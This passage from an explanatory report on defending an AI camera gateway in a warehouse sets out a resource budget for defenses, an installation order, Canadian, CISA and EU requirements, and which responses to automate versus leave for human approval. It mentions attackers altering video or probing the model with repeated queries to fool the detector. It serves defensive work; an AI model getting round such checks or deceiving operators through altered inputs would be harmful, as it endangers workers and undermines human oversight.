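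| Quotas, per source and overall | Under 1 ms | 1 MB | Time and memory |
| Format checks and isolated image decoding | 75 ms | 200 MB | 15 ms per photograph; memory |
| Comparison with earlier queries | 75 ms | 173 MB | 15 ms per photograph |
| Tracker caps | 80 ms | 1 MB | 2 ms per frame; memory |
| Policy and log | 5 ms | 50 MB | 0.1 ms per input; memory |
| Total | About 262 ms | About 535 MB | |

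Two of the assumed times are scaled up from measurements. Lee and colleagues' similarity detector took about 5 milliseconds per photograph on a server processor, and the table uses three times that. TrackShield added 0.99 to 1.20 milliseconds per frame on a more powerful board, and the table uses about twice that. The memory set aside for earlier queries can hold one day of shortened hashes.

On a normal day, the guard would use about a quarter of its core. During a flood of the smallest possible packets on a gigabit link, filtering almost 1.5 million packets a second would take about 745 milliseconds of each second, pushing the total slightly above what one core can do. The guard should then refuse uploads, which would bring the load down to about 840 milliseconds and leave enough time for the cameras. An operator has to choose in advance the order in which the guard drops work, and test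 it under flood conditions.

If the operator can't install everything at once, the light barrier should come first, followed by the packet filter, authentication, quotas, and caps on the detector and tracker. These controls still work against an attacker who knows about them. The operator can add the comparison with earlier queries later, and purifying every frame would be too slow.

### What official guidance and EU law ask for

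The Canadian guidance, which took effect on 15 July 2026, recommends rate limiting, automatic containment and a fail-safe mode that starts when certain thresholds are exceeded, all of which should keep working when the cloud is unavailable. It also recommends that operators keep tamper-resistant logs and confirm that every connection between AI and physical equipment has a safe fallback that doesn't rely on the AI.

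Operators can start with an exercise that the Canadian guidance suggests for a single device. They write down which decisions the device makes by itself, what inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails or an attacker takes it over, and what the fallback is. For the warehouse gateway, listing the inputs alone would show operators that a contractor's photographs go to the same model that protects workers.

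CISA's December 2025 document comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the Canadian centre. It tells operators to set thresholds at which a system reverts to conventional automation or manual control, and to add AI failures to their existing safety and incident plans. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The guidance is voluntary.

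European law is binding but less specific. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data. The duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

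The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not it contains AI. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings, provide security updates, and protect essential functions against denial-of-service attacks. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. These duties fall mainly on the gateway's vendor, not on the warehouse. Neither law sets a maximum false-positive rate or specifies which responses should be automatic, so vendors and operators make those choices.

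### When to wait for a person

One argument for requiring human approval is that alarms are weak evidence. If only 9 percent of them are real, most automatic blocks will affect honest clients. A supervisor may have information the guard has no access to, such as that staff began photographing a new product this morning. Human approval also makes it harder for an attacker to provoke a quarantine. CISA advises limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and adds that regular involvement keeps operators in practice for emergencies.

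Speed is the main argument for responding automatically. Someone can reach the conveyor within seconds of an attacker starting to alter the video, and no supervisor will read an alert that quickly. There may be nobody on duty at night, and a remote site may have no connection. People who receive hundreds of approval requests a day, nearly all of them about false alarms, can also start approving them without checking.

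The two positions conflict less than they seem to. CISA is concerned about AI systems that change a physical process, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A fixed rule that stops the belt when frames are missing is a conventional safety function and takes control away from the AI. Waiting for approval to stop the belt would make the warehouse more dangerous, but requiring approval to restart it would only reduce production somewhat.

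The operator can therefore decide which responses to automate by considering what could happen while waiting for a person to approve them. The guard should immediately stop the belt, refuse a request or slow down a client, because delay could cause harm and mistakes are easy to undo. A person should approve permanent changes, such as cancelling the contractor's certificate, and decide when a quarantined server may return to service.

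Some devices are dangerous to disconnect. In Tolay's framework, human confirmation is preferred or required before quarantining a hospital monitor or an access-control system. The guard still needs a rule for when nobody replies, such as blocking the device's internet connections while leaving its local alarms working.

The person who approves a restart also needs information that doesn't come from the system that may be compromised. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs with other instruments and their own senses. At the warehouse, the supervisor should walk to the aisle and look before restarting the belt, because the attacker may have altered the video on the screen.
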